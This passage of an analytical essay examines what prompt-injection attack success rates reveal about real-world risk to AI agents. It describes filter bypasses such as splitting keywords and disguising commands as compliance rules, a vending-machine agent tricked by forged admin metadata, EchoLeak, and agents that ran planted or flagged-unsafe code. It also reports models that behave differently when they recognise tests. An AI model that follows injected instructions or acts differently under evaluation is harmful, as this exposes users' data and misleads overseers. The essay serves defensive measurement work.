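The attackers got past the original filter either by breaking up key words with punctuation or by presenting the command as a compliance rule. The paper says the compliance trick worked in "1% of attempts (1 out of 360 submissions)", but one in 360 is 0.28%.

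The last row of the table is also hard to reconcile with the claim in the text that retraining stopped every attack that had broken up words. If so, at most one of the original ten successes should remain. But six emails succeeded against the retrained filter, so at least five of them must have failed against the original. Either the retrained filter missed something that the original had caught, or the agent happened to behave differently the second time.

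The three rates also reflect different levels of effort by attackers. Das and colleagues retrained the filter after the contest, so nobody could study the new version and write attacks for it. The 1.69% presumably comes from replaying old emails. The shared total suggests they also replayed the same emails without a filter. If so, many of the emails behind the 34% were written to get past a filter, and attackers who targeted an unprotected agent might have succeeded more often.

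The fall from 122 successes to 10 is still large, and the attackers had more help than an outsider would have. But the study had no group without the source code, so it can't show how much the code helped. Seeing which words the filter had deleted may have helped just as much.

A filter can also lower the attack success rate by preventing the agent from working, which a tester who measures only attacks would miss. Das and colleagues compared their filter, CommandSans, with a detector that blocks the agent whenever it suspects an attack. In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the detector reduced the attack success rate from 34.7% to zero, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed with no attack present from 69% to 7%. The retrained CommandSans filter let 3.5% of attacks through, and the agent completed 77% of its tasks.

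### What an outside tester cannot hold fixed

The researchers could switch their filter on and off while keeping everything else the same. A tester attacking a live product can't, because the host controls the product's parts and can change them during the test. The table shows how each part is likely to affect the measured success rate, compared with the same attacks on a fixed model on its own.

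| Hidden part | Likely effect on the measured rate |
|---|---|
| Model version | Down if the host switches to a more resistant model, up if it switches to a weaker one |
| Hidden instructions | Down if they warn the model about attacks, up if they make it more permissive |
| Filters | Down |
| Routing between models | Up or down, depending on which model answers |
| Memory | Up if earlier messages have built trust, down if they have aroused suspicion |
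| Rate limits | Down for the share of goals achieved, because testers can make fewer attempts |
| Account bans | Down if testers count blocked attempts as failures |

Rate limits and bans are the most misleading, because they can make a model look resistant when it has faced only a few attempts. Suppose 2% of attempts at a goal succeed and the host suspends the account after 10 attempts. The tester has an 18% chance of achieving the goal, but an attacker with ten accounts can make 100 attempts and has an 87% chance. If the tester keeps sending messages after the suspension and records each one as a failure, the measured success rate will also be too low.

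Bans can also raise the attack success rate. If the host suspends people mainly for crude attacks that would have failed anyway, and the testers leave the suspended accounts out of their results, the remaining attempts will be more skilful.

Routing matters more over repeated attempts. Suppose a host sends 90% of requests to a model that never carries out a certain attack, and the other 10% to a cheaper model that carries it out half the time. The success rate for a single attempt is 5%. If the host chooses a model independently for each request, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A tester who didn't know about the routing might wrongly attribute the 5% success rate to the main model.

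### Detecting a silent change

Hosts change what is behind an interface without announcing it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports on 189 endpoints, each offering one model from one host. The researchers queried them hourly for more than four months and tracked the probabilities each model assigned to its next token. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 of the endpoints (about 15%). Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be more stable because the published weights stay the same.

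The researchers asked some of the hosts about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly. The 37 suspected changes therefore remain unconfirmed, and the method can't show what changed or whether the changes made attacks easier. But a red-teaming competition can last a month, so the system being tested might easily change partway through.

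Many hosts don't reveal these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that needs only the model's output. It looks for "border inputs", where two next tokens are almost equally likely, so a tiny change to the model can noticeably alter how often each one appears. The researchers monitored 131 endpoints with it and report that it costs a thirtieth as much as alternative methods. They also give an example of a change to something other than the model, citing three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates altered the system prompts of the chatbot Grok on the social network X.

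A host that replaces the model for only some requests is harder to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to detect this by measuring how surprising each response would be if it came from the advertised model. Honest hosts use different temperatures and system prompts, but these tend to shift all the responses together. The method finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch and counts the responses that are still far more surprising than they should be.

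The researchers simulated hosts that replaced the model for 10% of requests, using real responses from the substitutes. With 200 requests, which cost less than 16 cents, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings. For each of the 26 honest endpoints, it raised false alarms in at most 7% of audits. In one combination, it never detected the substitution, even with 400 requests. The substitute was the previous version of the same model, served from the developer's own platform. When the same substitute came from another host, the method detected it 69% of the time with 200 requests.

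The method also needs the weights of the advertised model, so an outsider can't use it to check a closed model such as Claude or GPT-5.4. A tester can at least send the same requests at the start and end of the test to see whether the answers have shifted. Someone comparing two products can alternate between them, so that a change in one is less likely to coincide with the switch to the other.

None of this works well against a host that recognises the test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers dishonest hosts that detect benchmark questions or mix responses from the real model and a substitute. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a host could spot unusual audit queries and send them to the advertised model, while giving other customers a cheaper one. An audit can avoid this by using questions that resemble ordinary traffic. This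 is harder for testers who measure attack success, because many of their requests are attacks, which a host will find if it looks for them.

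## From a test result to a claim about real use

Suppose the email assistant's owner reads that 6% of test attacks succeeded, and concludes that about 6% of the hostile emails he receives will harm him. He is relying on five premises:

1. The measurement is valid, so 6% is close to the true success rate in the test.
2. The tested system matches the one he uses.
3. The testers' attacks and goals resemble those of real attackers.
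4. The system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.
5. An attack that the judge counts as a success causes harm.

Errors in the premises multiply. If real attackers succeed a third as often as the testers did, and half of their successes do no damage, then the 6% success rate in testing means that only 1% of real attacks do damage.

### The measurement, the system and the attackers

An attack can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with resistance. Having people check the verdicts addresses the usual objection, that judges make mistakes, but it doesn't rule out these other reasons. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, took 100 distinct prompt injections from real web pages and asked 13 models to summarise the pages, giving them each page in four formats. They checked all 5,200 responses by hand. The models followed 3.9% of the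 injections when they received the page as plain text and 0.2% when they received the server's complete response.

The complete response looks much safer, with an attack success rate of 0.2%, but in 25.8% of those runs the model produced no usable summary, mostly because the page was too long for it. Leaving out these runs would raise the rate only to about 0.3%. However, the small models had the most trouble with long pages and also followed injections most often, so some attacks would probably have succeeded if the models had been able to handle those pages.

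The experiment also shows why the tested system has to match the real one. With the same models and attacks, changing only the format changed the rate about twentyfold. An outside tester often can't confirm that the systems match, because the host can hide or change parts of the system.

A developer can at least measure how much a mismatch between testing and real use matters by comparing a forecast with what happens after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They counted misbehaviour in these replies, such as deceiving the user about tools, and counted it again in real use after release.

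Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 predicted 1.7 cases of one type of misbehaviour per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of that error to differences between the test environment and the product. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product's environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Developers can therefore reduce such errors by making the test environment more like the product.

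The attackers in a test are often unrepresentative on purpose, because testers choose difficult cases. Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with an existing OpenAI test built from prompts that had provoked misbehaviour before. Among kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the difficult prompts predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, barely better than a coin flip. The simulated conversations got it right 92% of the time. (The simulation was less impressive when little had changed. Over all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, it did no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same.)

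This study covers misbehaviour in ordinary use, not attacks, and attackers differ from ordinary users because they look for whatever works. A sample of last month's emails can show how often known attacks succeed, but it can't include an attack that somebody invents next month. Difficult tests are better at finding new attacks. The objection is therefore strong against using a red team's success rate as a forecast, but much weaker against using its findings as a list of things to fix.

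Outside testers can also make their samples more realistic. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts based on a public collection of conversations were less accurate than those based on private logs, but still informative.

### When a model recognises the test

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the measured success rate will be too low. The rate can also be too high, because a model may do something harmful in a simulation when it recognises that its actions have no consequences there.

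Current models are fairly good at recognising tests when asked to. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of conversations and agent sessions, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

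That trend could distort comparisons between old and new models. Suppose two models each follow 4% of attacks in real use and refuse whenever they recognise a test. If the older one recognises 20% of tests and the newer one 80%, their measured rates will be 3.2% and 0.8%, a fourfold difference even though they are equally vulnerable in real use.

The example assumes that models act on what they recognise, and the evidence for this is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tests how models handle hazardous tasks, both in single replies and when they control a simulated robot step by step. Where researchers could read the models' reasoning, models expressed suspicion that they were being tested in 19% of single replies and 6% of robot-control runs. Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of the runs where it expressed suspicion and 39% of its other runs.

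If suspicion caused the whole difference, a test that DeepSeek always recognised would understate its unsafe actions in real use by a factor of about 1.6. But the most obviously dangerous tasks might have prompted both the suspicion and the caution. In one run, the model reasoned that it was probably in a test where refusing might be correct, and then carried out the instruction anyway. *SayDo* finds no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes. Written reasoning is also an incomplete record of suspicion, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

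*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studied 37 open models and found that detecting a test, behaving differently in it and being controllable were only weakly related. Only one of 15 correlations between its measures was statistically significant. A tester therefore can't use a high recognition score to work out how much to adjust a success rate. There is still some evidence that recognising a test affects behaviour. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which models' safety-related behaviour changed when researchers altered the internal activity associated with test recognition.

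Safety training can also make test results harder to interpret. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) discusses work by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research in which training reduced models' covert misbehaviour but also made them more aware of their situation. Some of the measured improvement may have come from that awareness. When behaviour is known to differ between tests and real use, the paper recommends limiting a safety claim to the conditions the evidence covers.

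Testers can also make the test harder for a model to recognise. In the OpenAI study, models showed signs of recognising a test about as often in the simulated conversations as in real traffic, and far more often in traditional tests.

How well an attack success rate predicts real use depends partly on which signs of a test the assistant responds to. If it refuses because an email looks like a planted attack, it would probably refuse the same email in real use, so the measured rate is still a fair guide. But if it refuses because the inbox contains only five messages from obviously invented people, the owner of a real inbox won't have that protection. Testers could separate these cases by sending the same attacks to inboxes that differ only in how realistic they are.

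### What each claim needs

The four claims that people make from a success rate need different premises. This table is for claims about the deployed system.

| Premise | An attack is possible | It works this often | System A is safer than B | The deployment is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid measurement | One verified success | Yes | Yes, for both systems | Yes |
| Matching system | Yes | Yes | Yes, for both systems | Yes |
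| Realistic attacks | Only that a real attacker could make the attack | Yes, in realistic proportions | Yes, and fair to both systems | Yes, including the strongest likely attackers |
| Same behaviour outside tests | Yes | Yes | Any change must preserve the ranking | Yes |
| Success causes harm | No | No | Only if the claim is about harm | Yes |

A verified success proves that an attack can work against one combination of model version, instructions, tools and settings. The proof stands even if the assistant that sent the contract once resists the next 1,000 copies of the email. To show that the attack could also work in the deployed system, the tester needs a test system that matches it and some reason to think that the model didn't comply only because it recognised a simulation. The tester needs neither if the attack succeeds against the live product.

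One successful attack doesn't give a success rate unless the number of attempts is known. Testers who stop when they find a working attack may have made two attempts or 20,000. Even if they made exactly one attempt and it succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 2.5% to 100%.

A claim about frequency depends on every premise except the one about harm, and it stays true only while the system and its attackers stay much the same. Comparing two systems can be easier, because some errors affect both. If real attackers succeed against each system half as often as the testers did, the ranking is still correct. The ranking can be wrong if the error differs between the systems, as it would if only one of them recognised that it was being tested.

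Safety is the hardest claim to support. A low success rate doesn't establish it, because attackers can make many attempts, the testers may have missed the attack that works, and a single success may ruin the owner. Even a test with no successes only puts an upper limit on the success rate of the attacks it sampled. Attacks and products also keep changing. Gavish (2026), of Google's security team, writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that no one can solve indirect prompt injection once and then move on.

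A system can meet this standard without a guarantee that every attack will fail. The owner needs good reason to think that the harm will be tolerable, and much of that reason can come from limits on what the assistant is allowed to do. If the assistant has no way to send mail, no email can make it send the contract to a stranger, however often attacks succeed in other tests.

### From a rate to a number of successes

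The number of successes depends on how many attacks a system meets as well as how often they work. Suppose a company runs email assistants for 10,000 customers, and together the assistants read one million documents a day. One document in 100,000 carries an attack, and 1% of attacks succeed. The expected number of successes is

1,000,000 × 1/100,000 × 1% = 0.1 per day

The company would see one successful attack every ten days, or about 37 a year, so this is a regular problem for it. An individual customer whose assistant reads 100 documents a day would go more than 270 years on average before an attack succeeded.

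Now suppose that one attacker picks out one customer and makes 200 independent attempts, each with a 0.5% chance of success. The probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.995<sup>200</sup> = 63%

Each attempt is half as likely to succeed as in the company's example, but at least one attempt against this customer will probably succeed. The same product can therefore pose little risk to most users and a large risk to a targeted journalist or executive.

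The company's average could also hide long quiet periods followed by bursts of successful attacks, because real attacks are often copies of one another. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections they collected from the web. If one template in 100 always worked and the rest never did, the company might go months without a successful attack, then have ten a day while a working template was in circulation.

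The invented figures are close to those Khodayari and colleagues measured. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. In their summarising test, small models followed 4.2% of injections and closed commercial models followed 0.6%. If injections were as common as in the archive, a service that used the closed models to summarise a million pages a day would follow one about every 20 days.

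Most of these injections would do little damage. Only 10 of the 11,722 pages in the full collection, which includes pages from two other sources, contained attempts to extract secrets or hidden instructions. If those attempts worked as often as the rest, one would succeed against the service about every 60 years, compared with every 20 days for injections of any kind.

Neither figure is a forecast for the email assistant. The researchers searched for known phrases, so they will have missed unusual attacks, and they didn't search private email at all. They also weighted each distinct injection equally when calculating success rates, even though some appear on many more pages than others.

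### From successes to harm

An attack can be judged successful without doing any harm. In the summarising test, some successes consisted only of a model switching to German because a web page told it to. An assistant that obeys a harmless instruction from a stranger may also obey a harmful one that arrives in the same way, although models are more likely to refuse requests that look malicious. A harmless success is therefore good evidence of a weakness, but poor evidence that the weakness would lead to a loss.

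Whether a successful attack causes a loss depends first on the system's permissions. The software developer Willison (2025) argues that data theft becomes possible when a system combines access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these blocks the theft, even if the model is just as easy to fool. Owners grant different permissions. In a survey by the security company Menlo, cited in TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email and 20% to financial accounts.

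Detecting an attack helps only if it happens in time. The same article describes a test in which researchers at Salt Labs emailed disguised code to an account connected to the AI agent Manus. Manus decoded and ran the code before warning the owner. A tester who counted warnings as failed attacks would have recorded this attack as failed, even though the code ran. A patch has since closed the flaw.

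Some damage can also be undone. An owner can restore a deleted calendar entry, but he can't make a competitor forget a contract.

To see how these factors combine, take the company's 37 successes a year and suppose that:

- in half of them, the assistant has the permissions that the attack needs, which leaves about 18
- alarms stop 80% of those before any damage, which leaves between three and four
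- the owner can reverse half of the remaining damage, which leaves about two cases of lasting harm a year

Multiplying these fractions is valid only if each one is measured on the attacks that got past the earlier steps. An alarm that stops 80% of all attacks may stop a much smaller share of those that work on the model. In the data injection tests by Choi and colleagues, a detector flagged about a third of ordinary injections and none of the forged data. If the alarms missed every successful attack, the company would have nine cases of lasting harm a year instead of two.

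It is also easy to count a safeguard twice. If the 1% came from a test of the complete product with its alarms switched on, the calculation should not reduce it by another 80% for the same alarms.

### Tests that reached real systems

Wallace and colleagues used GPT-Red, OpenAI's attacking program, first in a simulation and then against a working business, a vending machine in OpenAI's office. An AI agent built by Andon Labs runs the machine. It talks to customers on Slack, tracks stock, sets prices and orders products. GPT-Red had a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on, but incomplete information about the model and software behind the real agent.

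The attack achieved all three of its goals against the real agent: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, getting the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and canceling another customer's order. The successful message contained false metadata that made it appear to come from a trusted administrator.

This result is good evidence that an attack developed in simulation can work on a live system, with whatever protections it has. It comes from a single deployment, so it can't be used to estimate a success rate. It also doesn't show how much the false identity helped, because no ordinary customer made the same requests for comparison. The harm was small and mostly reversible, since somebody could reset a price or reinstate an order. An agent with the same weakness and control of a company's payments could do far more damage.

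In their two penetration tests, Eykholt and colleagues at IBM verified more about what happens after an attack succeeds. They attacked an isolated copy of the agent that fixes bugs on GitHub, to avoid disrupting the live service. They took over its host machine and confirmed that they could change the fixes it proposed. On the platform for building agents, they found security certificates on the host and files left over from earlier sessions. Those files created a risk that one customer could see another's data, though the paper doesn't report that this happened.

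Several safeguards that the developers were counting on did not work:

- The GitHub agent's developers treated a user's request for the agent's help as consent to everything it then did. But users could not consent to hidden instructions that they never saw.
- The company's existing monitoring raised no alarm, because the malicious actions came from a trusted internal service instead of an outside address.
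- On the second product, the model identified the testers' code as potentially unsafe and ran it anyway.

The GitHub agent also explained its work in detail when an attack failed, and anyone could practise on their own project before attacking someone else's. Real attackers could therefore have adapted their attacks much as testers do, so a test with adaptive attacks is more realistic here than one with a fixed set.

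Eykholt and colleagues recommend running an agent's code in isolation with as few permissions as possible, restricting its outgoing connections, checking its inputs and outputs, and logging what it does. Isolation and restricted connections could greatly reduce the harm from a successful injection without changing how often the model follows injected instructions. A tester who reported only that rate would then find no improvement.

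### Attacks and flaws outside the laboratory

People are already planting prompt injections, but most on the open web are crude. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of the injections in their collection simply told the model to abandon its task and do something else. More than half were meant to disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense. Thousands of others were meant to protect a site's content from AI companies or to expose automated visitors, while about 1,500 were meant to promote a product, source or person, and only 13 to obtain secret data.

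Google searched the same public archive and also found mainly pranks, advertising and attempts to keep AI agents away. It saw few attempts at data theft and no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. However, the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't say how many pages this represents, so the total could still be small.

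Attackers show some signs of organisation. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint found the same templates on multiple sites and took this as a sign of shared tools, but that neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated coordinated campaigns. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that another security company, Zscaler, had found sites with hidden text meant to get AI agents to make cryptocurrency payments. These sites show what attackers want, but they don't show whether any agent made a payment.

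Confirmed flaws in products provide a different kind of evidence because they show what a capable attacker could have done. The closest example to the email assistant is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Reddy and Gujral describe in *EchoLeak* how a single email could lead Copilot to leak private data without the user clicking on anything. The attack bypassed several protections in turn, including a classifier Microsoft had built to detect such emails.

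Security researchers at Aim Labs reported the EchoLeak flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft had released a fix by June, according to Willison. In an assessment dated 14 June and included in GCVE (2025), a public database of software vulnerabilities, the US cybersecurity agency CISA rated the technical impact as total and judged that attackers could automate the attack, but recorded no exploitation. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) also reports no evidence of malicious use. EchoLeak is therefore evidence that a stranger's email could steal data from a widely used assistant, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

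Evidence of attacks on real users is scarcer. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* describes a file that Forever Security says it found on a customer's computer. Coding agents take instructions from files with that name. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes but contained instructions to install malware and send out the tokens that keep a user logged in. The company says it stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage.

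Forever Security couldn't establish how the file got there. It later reproduced the attack on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which supports its account of what the file could do. The account of the incident itself comes only from the company.

### Why success rates don't predict incident counts

Incident counts leave out attacks that nobody notices. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes a demonstration by the security company Check Point of a flaw that OpenAI has since fixed. ChatGPT passed a user's email to another account while answering the user's question as normal, so a real victim would have had no reason to report anything. Companies can miss attacks too. Eykholt and colleagues found that developers did not always log an agent's internal steps, so an investigator might know that a file had leaked but be unable to trace the leak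 to a planted instruction.

Failed attacks are even less likely to appear in the counts, and searches of the web miss pages that show their hidden text only to AI agents. Careless counting can also inflate the figure. Of the 31,206 suspicious passages that Khodayari and colleagues first collected, 15,387 were real injections. Many of the others were in tutorials and articles about prompt injection.

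Even a complete count would not follow from a laboratory success rate, because the number of reported incidents also depends on how many attacks people make and how many successes come to light. Consider two invented products:

| Product | Attacks per year | Success rate | Successes | Share reported | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 100,000 | 0.5% | 500 | 10% | 50 |
| Obscure | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 10% | 5 |

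The popular product resists attacks ten times as well as the other but has ten times as many reported incidents. Someone who chose the product with fewer incidents would therefore get the one that is easier to attack. Predicting incident counts from attack success rates would also rank the two products in the wrong order.

The number of attacks can also change in response to the success rate. Google argues that attackers weigh costs against benefits, and expects more attacks as AI systems become more valuable targets and automation makes attacks cheaper. Some attackers might give up if defences improve, and incidents would then fall proportionally more than the success rate. But if people also give their agents access to more email and bank accounts, attackers have more to gain from each success, and incidents could rise while the measured success rate falls.
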